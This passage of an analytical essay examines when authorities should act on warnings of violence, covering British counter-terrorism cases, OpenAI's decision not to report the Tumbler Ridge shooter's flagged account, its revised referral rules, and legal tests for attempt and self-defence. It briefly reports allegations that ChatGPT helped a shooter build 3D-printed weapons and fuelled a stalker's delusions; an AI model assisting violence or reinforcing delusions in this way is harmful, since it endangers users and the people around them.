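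When a car brakes for a shadow, the driver may be annoyed or even hurt. A false alarm about a person's intentions also accuses him of planning to kill someone, and a record of that accusation could turn up when he applies for a job.

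## What happened when police and public bodies acted early, late or not at all?

Inquiries, courts and official reviewers have reconstructed some decisions in detail, including what the authorities knew at the time. In five British cases between 2004 and 2024, the authorities had from fourteen hours to several years to act.

### Replacing the fertiliser

In early 2003 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, began to investigate a network that appeared to give al-Qaeda financial and logistical support. A year later the investigation, Operation Crevice, uncovered a bomb plot. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Could 7/7 Have Been Prevented?* (2009), a parliamentary review, gives this sequence for 2004:

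| Date | What investigators learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | Omar Khyam seemed to be a courier for the network | Put him under limited surveillance |
| Early February | There was a bomb plot, probably aimed at Britain | Made the case MI5's top priority |
| 20 February | An electronics expert from Canada was advising Khyam on remote detonators, and staff at a storage depot reported a 600 kg bag of fertiliser | Inspected the storage unit |
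| From 22 February | Khyam was considering targets, including a shopping centre, a nightclub and the gas supply | Watched him constantly and replaced the fertiliser with an inert substance |
| March | Khyam seemed "jumpy", and the plotters talked of leaving the country | Arrested the main suspects between 29 March and 1 April |

Until MI5 replaced the fertiliser, which had been in storage since November, every extra day of watching risked a bombing. After that, the main danger was that the plotters had more fertiliser elsewhere, which MI5 could not rule out.

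The earlier option-value example, with its 50 per cent chance of an attack, 1,000 units of harm and burden of 200, illustrates the value of such a swap. Suppose the police have secretly replaced the man's materials, are 90 per cent sure that he has no others, and expect a failed attack to harm nobody. Even if an attacker were certain to strike tonight, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 0.9 × (1,000 − 200), or 360 units, compared with 300 for acting today.

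The investigators wanted the extra time to collect evidence for a trial and to look for other plots. They stopped waiting when the talk of leaving the country began to sound like a plan to escape after an attack. They arrested eight people. A jury convicted five of conspiracy to cause explosions and acquitted two, and the eighth faced trial in Canada. The five received life sentences with minimum terms of 17½ or 20 years, and judges later shortened two of those terms on appeal.

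This method only works if the plotters need special materials and keep them where someone can get at them unnoticed.

The operation also took up nearly all of MI5's resources, including about 34,000 hours of surveillance and another 45,000 of monitoring and transcription. Khyam met Mohammed Siddique Khan and Shazad Tanweer, whom MI5 had not identified and did not think were directly involved in the bomb plot. After the arrests, MI5 began to work through his group's contacts, but a different group soon started talking about attacks in Britain and the United States and became the new priority. On 7 July 2005, Khan, Tanweer and two others bombed the London transport system and killed 52 people. The formula for the best moment to act covers one suspect at a time, so it leaves out what the same officers could have been doing elsewhere.

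### The disagreement over the aircraft plot

In August 2006 British police accused about two dozen people of plotting to bomb transatlantic aircraft with liquid explosives (EBSCO, *London Trans-Atlantic Bomb Plot*). The arrests may have come sooner than the police wanted. A senior British official cited in an NBC News report said the police had planned to continue their surveillance (Roston and Myers, 2006, *Source*). According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, the British had been willing to let one suspect go ahead with part of the plan, but the Americans objected. A British official also said the Americans had pressed for the immediate arrest in Pakistan of the suspected ringleader, Rashid Rauf, and had threatened to seize him themselves if necessary.

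These accounts came from anonymous officials. Frances Townsend, President Bush's homeland security adviser, said the two countries had not disagreed, but another American official acknowledged a disagreement about timing.

Andy Hayman, a senior Metropolitan Police officer at the time, later said he believed the White House had grown nervous as the British reported more and more evidence. The Times' *Cheney 'put airline bomb plot case in jeopardy with arrest order'* reported the claim that Washington had ordered Rauf's arrest, forcing British police to act before they had all their evidence. The suspects had not yet bought the airline tickets that would have been the clearest proof of their intent.

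The prosecution largely succeeded without the tickets, although it took two trials. Juries convicted seven of the eight defendants, three of them for plotting to blow up seven airliners.

If the police had waited for a suspect to buy a ticket, they would probably still have had time to stop him at the airport. But they would have had to rely on having identified every plotter, with several aircraft at stake. Analysts told NBC that American officials had been quicker to act than the British ever since the Americans missed chances to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two governments with the same evidence can reasonably choose different dates to act if one cares more about convictions and the other about its own citizens on the aircraft. If the less patient one makes an arrest first, the other may have to act too, because the news can prompt the remaining suspects to flee or attack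 at once.

### Twelve arrests and no charges in Britain

On 8 April 2009 police in the north-west of England arrested twelve men, nearly all of them Pakistani students, in an investigation called Operation Pathway. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Sher and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2015), the police had read an apparently personal email as code for an imminent attack. The email discussed the weather and plans for an Islamic wedding between the 15th and the 20th of that month.

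The police also rushed the raids, bringing the arrests forward after Bob Quick, then head of counter-terrorism policing, accidentally showed details of the operation to photographers outside Downing Street. But neither the police nor the security services thought that this had compromised the raids, according to The Guardian's *Lord Carlile calls inquiry into terror bomb plot raids* (2009).

Within a week the police had collected 3,887 exhibits, including 127 phones and SIM cards. They found maps with places marked on them and photographs of public places, but no explosives. They detained three of the men for 13 days, then released them without charge. The Home Office served the three with deportation orders, and officials moved them straight into immigration detention. None of the twelve men was charged in Britain.

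Lord Carlile, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, examined the operation later that year. He concluded that the police might have made fewer arrests and held the men for less time if they had promptly consulted prosecutors about the evidence. Mamon, in *Lord Carlile criticises police procedures*, adds that Carlile found no accusation of a specific offence in the interviews up to 17 April. The police were surprised when prosecutors advised that there were no grounds for holding the men beyond 21 April. Mamon, who belongs to a group that campaigns against terrorism laws, thinks the police arrested seven of the men merely for knowing the others. *UK police criticised over 'combat-style' anti-terror arrests* (2009) reports that Carlile was less critical of the original decision and thought there was evidence to justify some of the arrests.

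A tribunal later took a much graver view of one suspect, Abid Naseer. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Terror suspects cannot be deported to Pakistan in case of ill-treatment* (2010), the tribunal accepted MI5's assessment that he had emailed an al-Qaeda associate about an imminent attack, although it relied partly on secret evidence. The Independent reported that the judge called him an al-Qaeda operative who was still a serious threat, but ruled that human rights law prevented his return to Pakistan.

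The twelve Pathway arrests therefore can't all simply be counted as false positives. The authorities had some reason to fear Naseer and apparently much less reason to suspect several of the others, but the police arrested them all in the same raids. Watching for longer might have let them distinguish a plotter from his friends, but waiting until the 15th could have been disastrous if their reading of the email was right.

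Officers spent about ten days searching the homes of some of the men, and most of the students gave up their courses and left the country. Three of them took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which found no violation in their 13 days of detention without charge.

### One night to decide

The police had far less time before Pope Benedict XVI's visit to London in September 2010. Anderson (2011), Carlile's successor, reconstructed the night in *Operation Gird*. At about 4.30 on a Thursday afternoon, a man told the Metropolitan Police that he had overheard five street cleaners discussing an attack on the Pope's vehicle the next day. He said they had talked about how to stop the vehicle, and that someone had stolen ten uniforms from their depot.

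The counter-terrorism command heard about this only at 11.16 that night. Initial checks suggested that police had once arrested and released one of the men over the Madrid bombings. At 3.40 in the morning, senior officers considered five options: doing nothing, putting the men under surveillance, searching them without arresting them, arresting and searching them, or cancelling or curtailing the Pope's visit. They chose to arrest and search the men. Those at an earlier meeting had concluded that disrupting the men covertly might not work.

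Police spoke to the informant at 4.30 to test his credibility, nearly an hour after that meeting had confirmed the plan. They arrested the five men at 6.22 and a sixth later that day. That afternoon they learned that the man arrested over Madrid was someone else with the same name. Police released all six within 42 hours, and none was charged.

Anderson found no reason to believe that there had ever been a plot. He also judged that the police had used their powers lawfully and appropriately, given what they could reasonably suspect at the time. But almost half of the 14 hours between the tip and the arrests passed before the specialists heard about the tip. If they had known sooner, they might have discovered the mistake about Madrid in time, or questioned the informant before choosing among the options. Passing on a warning quickly gives the interceptor more time to check it, even if the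 response is no faster.

### Southport: years of warnings

On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, then 17, murdered three girls at a Taylor Swift-themed dance class in Southport and tried to kill ten other people. He had been referred three times to Prevent, the government's programme for steering people away from terrorism.

In April 2026, Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired High Court judge, published the first report of the public inquiry into the Southport attack. He concluded that the attack could and should have been prevented. He found it "highly likely" that the murders would not have happened if agencies had managed the risk properly, according to V2 Radio's *Axel Rudakubana's parents could have prevented Southport attack, inquiry finds*. He also blamed the attacker's parents, who he said could almost certainly have prevented the attack by acting differently.

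The central failure in Rudakubana's case was that no organisation, alone or with others, took "ownership of the risk", in Fulford's words, quoted in *‘Fundamental failure’ by police and agencies to assess risk* (Jacques, 2026). In Operation Crevice, a joint group of MI5 and police officers met frequently and had to decide formally when to make arrests. The agencies dealing with Rudakubana could each leave the decision to another, and nobody had to choose between acting and waiting. They therefore kept waiting by default, even though they had years in which to try measures much lighter than arrest.

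The second phase of the Southport inquiry began on 8 September 2026 with two weeks of seminars on people fixated on violence (Barlow, 2026, *Families hope second phase of Southport inquiry will bring change*). One difficulty is deciding which agency should deal with someone who is fascinated by killing but may have no political cause. In October, an adviser to the Local Government Association asked for clearer guidance so that councils would not have to decide whether such a person is a potential terrorist (Merrick, 2026, *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance*).

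The inquiry also questioned technology companies, including OpenAI, about what they notice and report. YouTube's head of UK public policy, Alexander Rawle, said that the police would be "inundated" if the company reported every piece of hate speech it removed, and that nobody had asked it to, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. The inquiry's barrister seemed to think the police might want this information. Reporting only threats and incitement would produce fewer false positives than reporting all hate speech, but would also miss more people.

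A few minutes before he left home to carry out the attack, Rudakubana watched footage of a bishop being stabbed. News organisations had published the same footage on YouTube, where adults could watch it, so viewing it would have been very weak evidence that any one person was planning an attack, even though it looks like a last warning in hindsight.

### What case histories leave out

All five cases became public because they ended in deaths, a trial or controversial arrests. When a teenager loses interest in violence after a few months with a social worker, there is no inquiry report, and nobody can be sure that he would ever have attacked. We can't tell from these five cases how common such outcomes are.

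These cases also don't show whether it is better to wait. In Crevice, investigators kept watching for weeks and the plotters received long sentences, while Pathway, where the police hurried, ended without charges in Britain. But the Crevice team had found 600 kg of fertiliser and heard a plotter considering targets, whereas the Pathway police had no explosives to replace. If they had waited, they might have built a case against Naseer, or there might have been an attack.

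Weak signals look strong in hindsight. The Intelligence and Security Committee printed a diagram of tens of thousands of telephone numbers from early 2004 and labelled two that investigators later linked to Khan. Without the labels, nobody would pick them out. The evidence also grows after an attack, because people search for the attacker's name. Nearly two years after the London bombings, the head of MI5 told the Committee that more references to Khan had turned up in the previous week or two, including some that had never reached MI5's records.

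Fulford said he had put hindsight out of his mind, according to The Lead's *Victims at the heart of a damning inquiry*. But his inquiry was about one attacker, and the natural comparison is with other young people who had similar records and hurt nobody. Suppose 1 in 200 young people with such records would attack. That would be far below the 1 in 45 threshold for detention in the earlier 1,000-person example, but three times the threshold for offering support. Fulford could therefore be right that someone should have managed the risk, even if nobody could have predicted this attack with much confidence. His stronger claim, that managing it would very probably have prevented the murders, depends on how well the measures would have worked, which is hard to judge from one case.

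People whom the authorities wrongly suspect are even harder to count. Anderson managed to meet only two of the six men in Operation Gird, and the full story of that night came out only because Carlile had decided to review it. Most of the roughly 4,000 telephone numbers linked to Operation Crevice had nothing to do with the plot, and few of their users can have known that MI5 had checked them.

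## How do AI companies decide when to report a user who may become violent?

In the British cases, the police or MI5 decided when to act. AI companies now see some warnings before the police do, because people describe violent thoughts and plans to chatbots. A company can refuse to answer, close the account or call the police, but it can't visit the user or take away a gun. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, made the best-documented decision of this kind eight months before a mass shooting in Canada.

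### The Tumbler Ridge case

Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account. About a dozen employees discussed her messages, and some urged managers to contact Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which drew on *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI's rule for contacting police at the time required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Managers decided that her case did not meet it, so they banned the account but did not tell the police.

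Van Rootselaar used a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. She continued to talk with ChatGPT about firearms until February 2026, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026). On 10 February, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured. The public learned of the flag and the ban about ten days later, through reports such as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

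The police had visited her home over mental-health concerns and temporarily removed guns from it, according to SFist (2026). She had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone connected this information with the chats before the attack.

Combining the messages with the person's history could have changed what was justified. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users who write such messages will attack someone, and a history of police visits and guns at home is 20 times as common among those who will as among those who won't. Based on the messages alone, the risk would be 0.1 per cent, below even the threshold for offering support in the earlier 1,000-person example. Adding the history would raise it to about 2 per cent, well above that threshold but just short of the one for detention.

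### Waiting without watching

A test of imminence conflates how likely an attack is with how soon it will happen. Even a reviewer who was certain in June that Van Rootselaar would attack the following February could not have called the attack imminent in the ordinary sense. The test therefore made a report less likely during the months when the police had the most time to try a gentle intervention.

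Waiting can be sensible while the company can still learn more, since many people write violent fiction or vent their anger and then lose interest. But OpenAI banned the account without alerting anyone who could help. After that, it could learn more only if the user came back and its system for spotting banned users recognised her, which the system failed to do.

Suppose a flagged user has a 2 per cent chance of committing an attack that would cause 1,000 units of harm, and a police visit would have a 40 per cent chance of preventing it but impose a burden of 5 units. Reporting the user now is worth 0.02 × 0.4 × 1,000 − 5, or 3 units. If the company keeps watching instead, it has a 1 in 10 chance of learning that the risk is 20 per cent, and otherwise it learns that the risk is zero. Waiting, and reporting only if the risk is 20 per cent, is worth 0.1 × (0.2 × 0.4 × 1,000 − 5), or 7.5 units,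 provided the user doesn't attack in the meantime.

After a ban, the company gets that further evidence only if it recognises the user's next account. If the chance of that is 25 per cent, waiting is worth less than 2 units, and the company would do better to report the user at once. Waiting would be the better choice only if the chance were at least 40 per cent.

OpenAI had good reason to ban her, because ChatGPT might have gone on helping someone who was dangerous. But it could also have reported her. The drawback of reporting immediately is that, in this example, 98 of every 100 users reported would never have attacked anyone.

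Another OpenAI case shows why its managers might hesitate to report a user. A teenager in Texas role-played shooting his teachers and classmates, and uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of his school. OpenAI did not report him either, and employees know of no violence by him since, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which also relied on *The Wall Street Journal*. His conversations sound at least as alarming as the published descriptions of Van Rootselaar's June 2025 conversations. He may still have needed help, and the lack of known violence doesn't show that he was never dangerous.

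### The revised rule

OpenAI says it had begun to change its criteria before the Canadian government complained. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement had helped to refine them "several months ago". A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will contact the police. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would tell the police about the account it banned in June 2025.

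If those criteria were already in force before the attack, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had banned earlier, which would have given it a second chance to report Van Rootselaar. O'Leary mentions no such review, but she promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds of the automated systems.

The new rule still refers to imminence. In June 2025, OpenAI looked for "credible and imminent planning", while O'Leary describes a "potential risk of imminent violence". Reviewers no longer need to see a plan, but it isn't obvious how an account flagged eight months before an attack would qualify. A reviewer might consider the risk imminent if the user could attack at any time, even if the attack turns out to be months away. A reviewer who reads the word more strictly could make the same decision as in 2025.

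OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes how the company handles users who may become violent. Automated tools flag an account, and a trained reviewer reads the messages in context, along with any pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case or escalate it. OpenAI bans users who have seriously broken its rules. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI calls the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others. It tells only the user about most bans for violence, and the user can appeal.

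Some other measures fall between a ban and a call to the police. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress. OpenAI also planned to let adults name a trusted person to contact if they seemed to need support. These measures are meant mainly for people who may harm themselves, and an adult planning an attack could decline to name anyone.

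On 30 October OpenAI announced more early steps. ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse when the user's recent chats contain warning signs. OpenAI also plans to let it end conversations in which a user fixates on seriously harming someone (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new limits on discussing past mass attacks will apply to users of any age. These measures are quick and much less intrusive than a police visit, although they will inconvenience historians and novelists. But if nobody reviews a conversation after ChatGPT ends it, OpenAI will again have noticed a warning without telling anyone who could help.

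### More than 200 referrals

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison. *The Wall Street Journal*'s sources had put the usual number at about 15 to 30 a year. If both figures are right, OpenAI now makes referrals at more than 25 times its earlier rate. User growth seems unlikely to explain most of that increase.

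The number is still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, at most roughly one referral per million users in three months. Whether it is too small or too large depends on figures that OpenAI has not published, mainly how many of the people it referred were false positives, how many it flagged but did not refer, and what happened to both groups. OpenAI also did not say which countries the referrals went to or how many led to an arrest.

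Instead it linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a farmer in Brazil. The Brazilian authorities accused the farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt.

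Those dates put his arrest at around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began, and his case can't be one of the 200. The case may show that a referral can lead to an arrest, but the arrest doesn't prove that he would have killed anyone. His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. Without them, it is harder to tell whether he was making a plan or going along with a story.

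OpenAI publishes much more precise figures on other subjects than on violence referrals. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of child exploitation to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency government requests for user data, but gives no figure for violence referrals. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but according to Rijo it has not committed to including referrals by country or the number of bans.

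Nobody could count the false positives exactly, because a police visit may prevent an attack. But OpenAI could ask the police how often they found a weapon or closed the case after a first check. Without an audit, the company will mostly learn of missed cases from the news. An independent auditor could take a random sample of users whom OpenAI flagged but did not refer, and find out how many later came to the attention of the police.

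### When people review the flags

OpenAI uses human reviewers because software can detect violent language without identifying what the user intends. Before revising its rule, the company had said publicly that a reviewer could contact the police about an imminent threat to others, Gizmodo reported.

Human review takes time, which matters most when a company reports only imminent threats. If a user gives the first clear sign of an attack a day beforehand and the review takes a day, the police will hear too late. A company with slow reviewers therefore needs to refer users earlier, on weaker evidence. OpenAI set no time limits for its reviewers in the April statement, so outsiders can't tell how much of the lead time its reviews use up. In Operation Gird, the police lost much of their lead time because the tip was slow to reach the specialists.

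A reviewer can also wrongly clear someone. In a California lawsuit, a woman alleges that OpenAI flagged her former partner's account as a threat but that an employee restored it the next day. His chats allegedly named targets, and one was titled "Violence list expansion". According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*, she reported him to OpenAI in November 2025. She says the company called her report serious, but she heard nothing more. Police arrested him in January, and he faced charges including four counts of making bomb threats. No court has ruled on her allegations.

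If these claims are true, the woman gave OpenAI evidence of how the man was behaving towards her, which its reviewers could not get from the chats. A report from a potential victim should probably move a case to the front of the queue.

### The lawsuits

Families and survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting have also sued OpenAI, with 30 new suits filed by early September (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). The government of British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September, claiming that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

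The claim is plausible but hard to prove. The police already knew Van Rootselaar and had once removed guns from her home, so they might have treated a call from OpenAI as urgent, or they might have made another visit that changed little. Some of the earlier suits also alleged that OpenAI had aided and abetted the shooting, which is a separate question from whether it should have reported her.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police, but the company maintains that the account did not meet its reporting threshold at the time. Brian Fishman, its head of strategic risks policy, repeated this to the Southport inquiry, adding that experts in the legal team make such judgement calls and that the referral process has since improved. This account of his evidence comes from HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a news aggregator's summary that gets the month of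 the Canadian shooting wrong. OpenAI's defence shows at most that it followed its own rule, which could itself have been negligent.

On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chat logs, with limited redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. OpenAI and Altman had tried to keep the logs sealed. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes the ruling, which does not decide whether the company was negligent. If the logs include the June 2025 messages, other people will be able to judge what the reviewers saw, though they will have to set aside what she wrote later and what they know she did.

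### Report earlier, or publish more?

Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, argues that the police should decide whether a threat is credible, rather than the company's executives or staff. The police can check for earlier police visits and for guns, and they can send someone to talk to the user. Some of OpenAI's investigators made a similar case at a meeting in the summer of 2025, where staff from several departments reviewed about ten cases to work out when to call the police. The investigators wanted to report far more users, but the legal team wanted to give users more privacy, a view Altman had reportedly also expressed inside the company.

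OpenAI argued for restraint, saying that police arriving unannounced can distress a young person and their family. The company can't control what the police do with a referral, so it can't be sure their response will be mild. An officer might talk quietly with the user or arrive with a weapon drawn.

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposes lowering the threshold for reporting. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban, but warns that a low standard would expose innocent users to police investigation and encourage companies to monitor people more closely. He also thinks a duty to report would be hard to confine to chatbots, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write, including emails and private documents. He would first require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case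 and the number of people they report each year. If the standards then looked too strict, governments could set uniform ones.

Geist says people should judge OpenAI by its process and by whether the company followed it. But a company can faithfully follow a bad process, and publishing the rule in 2025 would not by itself have led anyone to call the police about Van Rootselaar. His proposal is more useful for finding out whether wider reporting does any good. Nobody can tell from the present figures whether the extra referrals in 2026 stopped attacks or mostly sent police to the homes of harmless people.

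The two sides could agree to use imminence to decide how quickly the police need to respond, rather than whether to report a user at all. An attack that seems hours away would justify an emergency call, while a serious but distant risk could go to a specialist team that checks existing records before approaching anyone. This would still produce more false positives than the old rule, and police forces would need the staff and training to respond gently.

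For now, OpenAI can largely set its own threshold. It suspended the accounts of hundreds of users who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons but did not tell the authorities, and the law did not require it to tell them, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers threatened to regulate AI companies, and David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, called for national rules on when the companies must contact the police. His government has since lost an election. Its departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, urged her successors to continue the lawsuit and keep pressing for changes to the criminal law, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

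Legislators may compare such a duty with some therapists' duty to warn a patient's intended victim. A therapist knows the patient and can ask more questions before deciding, whereas OpenAI's reviewers may have only a username and a transcript.

A legal duty would also cover only companies that can see what their users write. Adam Hadley, who runs the research group Tech Against Terrorism, told the Southport inquiry that people can download some AI models and run them on their own computers. No reviewer sees those conversations, and if the large companies reported more users, some of the most determined might switch to these models.

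## When does the law allow intervention before a harmful act?

The law allows intervention before a harmful act, but how early depends on the measure. Different rules cover arresting a person, convicting them of an attempt, killing them in self-defence, detaining them in hospital and ordering them to stay away from someone.

In England and Wales, a police officer may arrest anyone they reasonably suspect is about to commit an offence, if the arrest is necessary. The police could therefore arrest the man who may attack his former partner before he was guilty of attempted murder. The law of attempt determines whether a court could then convict him of that offence.

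### When preparation becomes an attempt

A person is guilty of an attempt only if they intend the crime and do more than prepare for it. Jurisdictions disagree about where preparation ends.

The *substantial step* test allows intervention earliest. It comes from the Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many American states have partly adopted. The step must strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose. *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* explains that the test rests on the premise that someone who acts on such a purpose is dangerous enough for the state to intervene, even if the crime is not yet close. Connecticut's statute uses this test (FindLaw, listed as current in January 2025), and New Jersey's is similar (Counsel Stack).

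The Code's examples of a substantial step include following the intended victim. A week before the attack, the man has followed his former partner, looked up ways to kill and bought a knife. A prosecutor could argue that this is already attempted murder. The man's lawyer would answer that most stalkers do not kill and that people buy knives for cooking, so the case might depend on his searches.

Wisconsin's statute combines two stricter tests. One, the test of *unequivocal conduct*, requires a person's actions to show clearly what he intends. In its strictest form, a court ignores anything he has said and looks only at his actions. An hour before the attack, the court would see only a man driving with a knife in his car, which could mean many things. His intent might become clear only when he forced her door.

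Under the *probable desistance* test, a court considers whether the defendant would have gone on to commit the crime if nothing had interrupted him. Of the legal tests, this one is the closest to judging how confident a prediction should be. Hardly any data exist on how many people abandon a planned attack, so judges and juries have to rely largely on their own sense of when people turn back.

Under the *dangerous proximity* test, the person must have come very near to completing the crime. The best-known example is the New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Rizzo* (1927). Charles Rizzo and three other men, two of them armed, drove around the Bronx looking for a man who was due to carry a payroll of about $1,200. Two police officers followed them and arrested all four. The court praised the police but overturned Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery because the men had not found the man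 they planned to rob. It added that a man who sets out armed to kill someone but cannot find him has not attempted murder.

In its opinion in *People v. Rizzo* (Counsel Stack), the lower court said that only the detectives' alertness had prevented the robbery. The other three men had not appealed, so their convictions stood, and the New York Court of Appeals could only suggest that the district attorney take their cases to the governor. In *People v. Gormley* (Midpage), other New York judges wrote that they would have upheld similar convictions without hesitation if *Rizzo* had not been decided.

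Unlike Rizzo, the man driving to his former partner's new home knows where to find her. He is more like an armed robber whom the police arrest a few blocks from the bank. Courts in Washington, D.C., treat the robber's conduct as an attempt, according to the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 3 of the Revised Criminal Code* (2017). The draft keeps the dangerous proximity test and has courts consider how serious the crime is as well as how near it was. A planned murder could therefore become an attempt sooner than a planned theft. Similarly, in the calculation of the best moment to act, a greater harm justifies acting on a lower probability.

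For a criminal attempt, English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". In *R v Geddes* (1996), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had entered a school's lavatory block with a knife, rope and masking tape, apparently to kidnap a boy, but had not yet approached any pupil.

The *last act* test, which some nineteenth-century English judges applied, sets the latest threshold for an attempt. A person is guilty only if he has done everything he believed necessary to commit the crime. A man who has raised his arm to strike someone would not be guilty of an attempt even one second before the blow.

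If prosecutors could prove that the man meant to kill her, the tests would probably give these results:

| Test | Where it applies | One week before | One hour before | One second before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial step | Connecticut, New Jersey | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Probable desistance | Wisconsin, in combination | Doubtful | Arguable | Yes |
| Unequivocal conduct | Wisconsin, in combination | No | Doubtful | Yes |
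| More than merely preparatory | England and Wales | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Dangerous proximity | New York, Washington, D.C. | No | Arguable as he nears her home | Yes |
| Last act | Older English cases | No | No | No |

A conviction for attempt requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but under the substantial step test the prosecution has to prove only what the defendant intended and did, not that he would have gone through with the attack. He could face a long prison sentence even if he would have changed his mind the next day.

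### Changing one's mind in time

The Model Penal Code treats conduct as a criminal attempt from an early stage, but partly makes up for this with a defence of *renunciation* for people who give up the crime after that point. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Voluntary Abandonment as a Defense to Attempt* (2015), many American jurisdictions have a similar defence. The renunciation must be voluntary, so the defence does not cover someone who stops because he is now more likely to be caught or the crime has become harder. It must also be complete, which rules out postponing the crime or choosing another victim.

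Suppose the man reaches his former partner's street, is horrified at himself and drives home. In New Jersey he would have a defence to attempted murder, but not if he turned back because he saw a patrol car, or because she was out and he meant to return the next day.

English law has no such defence. Someone who has already done enough to be guilty remains guilty if he stops, although the judge may pass a lighter sentence. If English law made people guilty as early as the Code does, a man could be guilty a week before the harmful act and have less legal reason to stop.

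The defence helps only people who abandon their plan before anyone stops them, so someone the police arrest a week before the planned act can't use it.

### Self-defence before the attack

The person who intervenes may also be the person threatened. In most American states, she may use deadly force only if she reasonably believes she faces an *imminent* threat of death or serious injury. Her belief does not have to be correct.

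The Supreme Court of North Carolina applied this rule strictly in *State v. Norman* (1989). Judy Norman's husband had beaten her for about twenty years, forced her into prostitution and often threatened to kill her. In June 1985 she shot him while he slept. A jury convicted her of voluntary manslaughter, and the judge sentenced her to six years in prison. The state's Court of Appeals ordered a new trial, holding that the jury should have been allowed to consider self-defence. The Supreme Court reversed that decision.

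The Supreme Court of North Carolina reasoned that the imminence rule keeps deadly force as a last resort and makes it more certain that an attack would have happened. It found that Norman had "ample time and opportunity" to use other means. But she had tried several. She had left him more than once, and each time he found her, brought her home and beat her. Deputies who came the day before the shooting said they needed a warrant to arrest him, and she was afraid he would kill her if she filed a complaint. When she told him on the day of the shooting that she would have him committed for treatment, he said he would see anyone coming for him and cut her throat first.

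Some American jurisdictions let a jury consider self-defence when a woman has killed an abuser who was not attacking her, but many do not, according to *Killing One's Abuser*. Such killings are a minority. In a survey of battered women's cases by the legal scholar Holly Maguigan, 75 per cent of the killings took place during a confrontation, and the man was asleep in only 8 per cent.

### Is imminence only a sign of necessity?

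Many criminal lawyers think imminence matters only as evidence that force is necessary. If an attack is seconds away, there is usually no time to escape or call the police. But sometimes the last safe chance to act comes much earlier. *Defending Imminence* (Ferzan, 2004) discusses Paul Robinson's example of a kidnapper who tells his captive that he will kill him in a week. Each morning, when the kidnapper brings food, the captive has a chance to kill him and escape. Robinson thinks the captive may act as early as he must to defend himself effectively, and need not wait until the kidnapper is standing over him with a knife.

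In Robinson's example, the captive's last chance to prevent the attack comes before it begins. A rule based on imminence depends on how soon the attack will happen, while one based on necessity depends on how soon the defender will be unable to prevent it. The Model Penal Code moves towards necessity by requiring the defender to believe that force is "immediately necessary" on the present occasion. Robinson worries that even this wording might make the captive wait until the last morning. In practice, some states that use "immediately" have been stricter than those that use "imminent".

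Kimberly Ferzan, an American law professor, argues that imminence matters in its own right. In her view, self-defence is a right to respond to aggression, and aggression requires an act, much as a crime requires conduct as well as a guilty mind. She treats imminence as that act.

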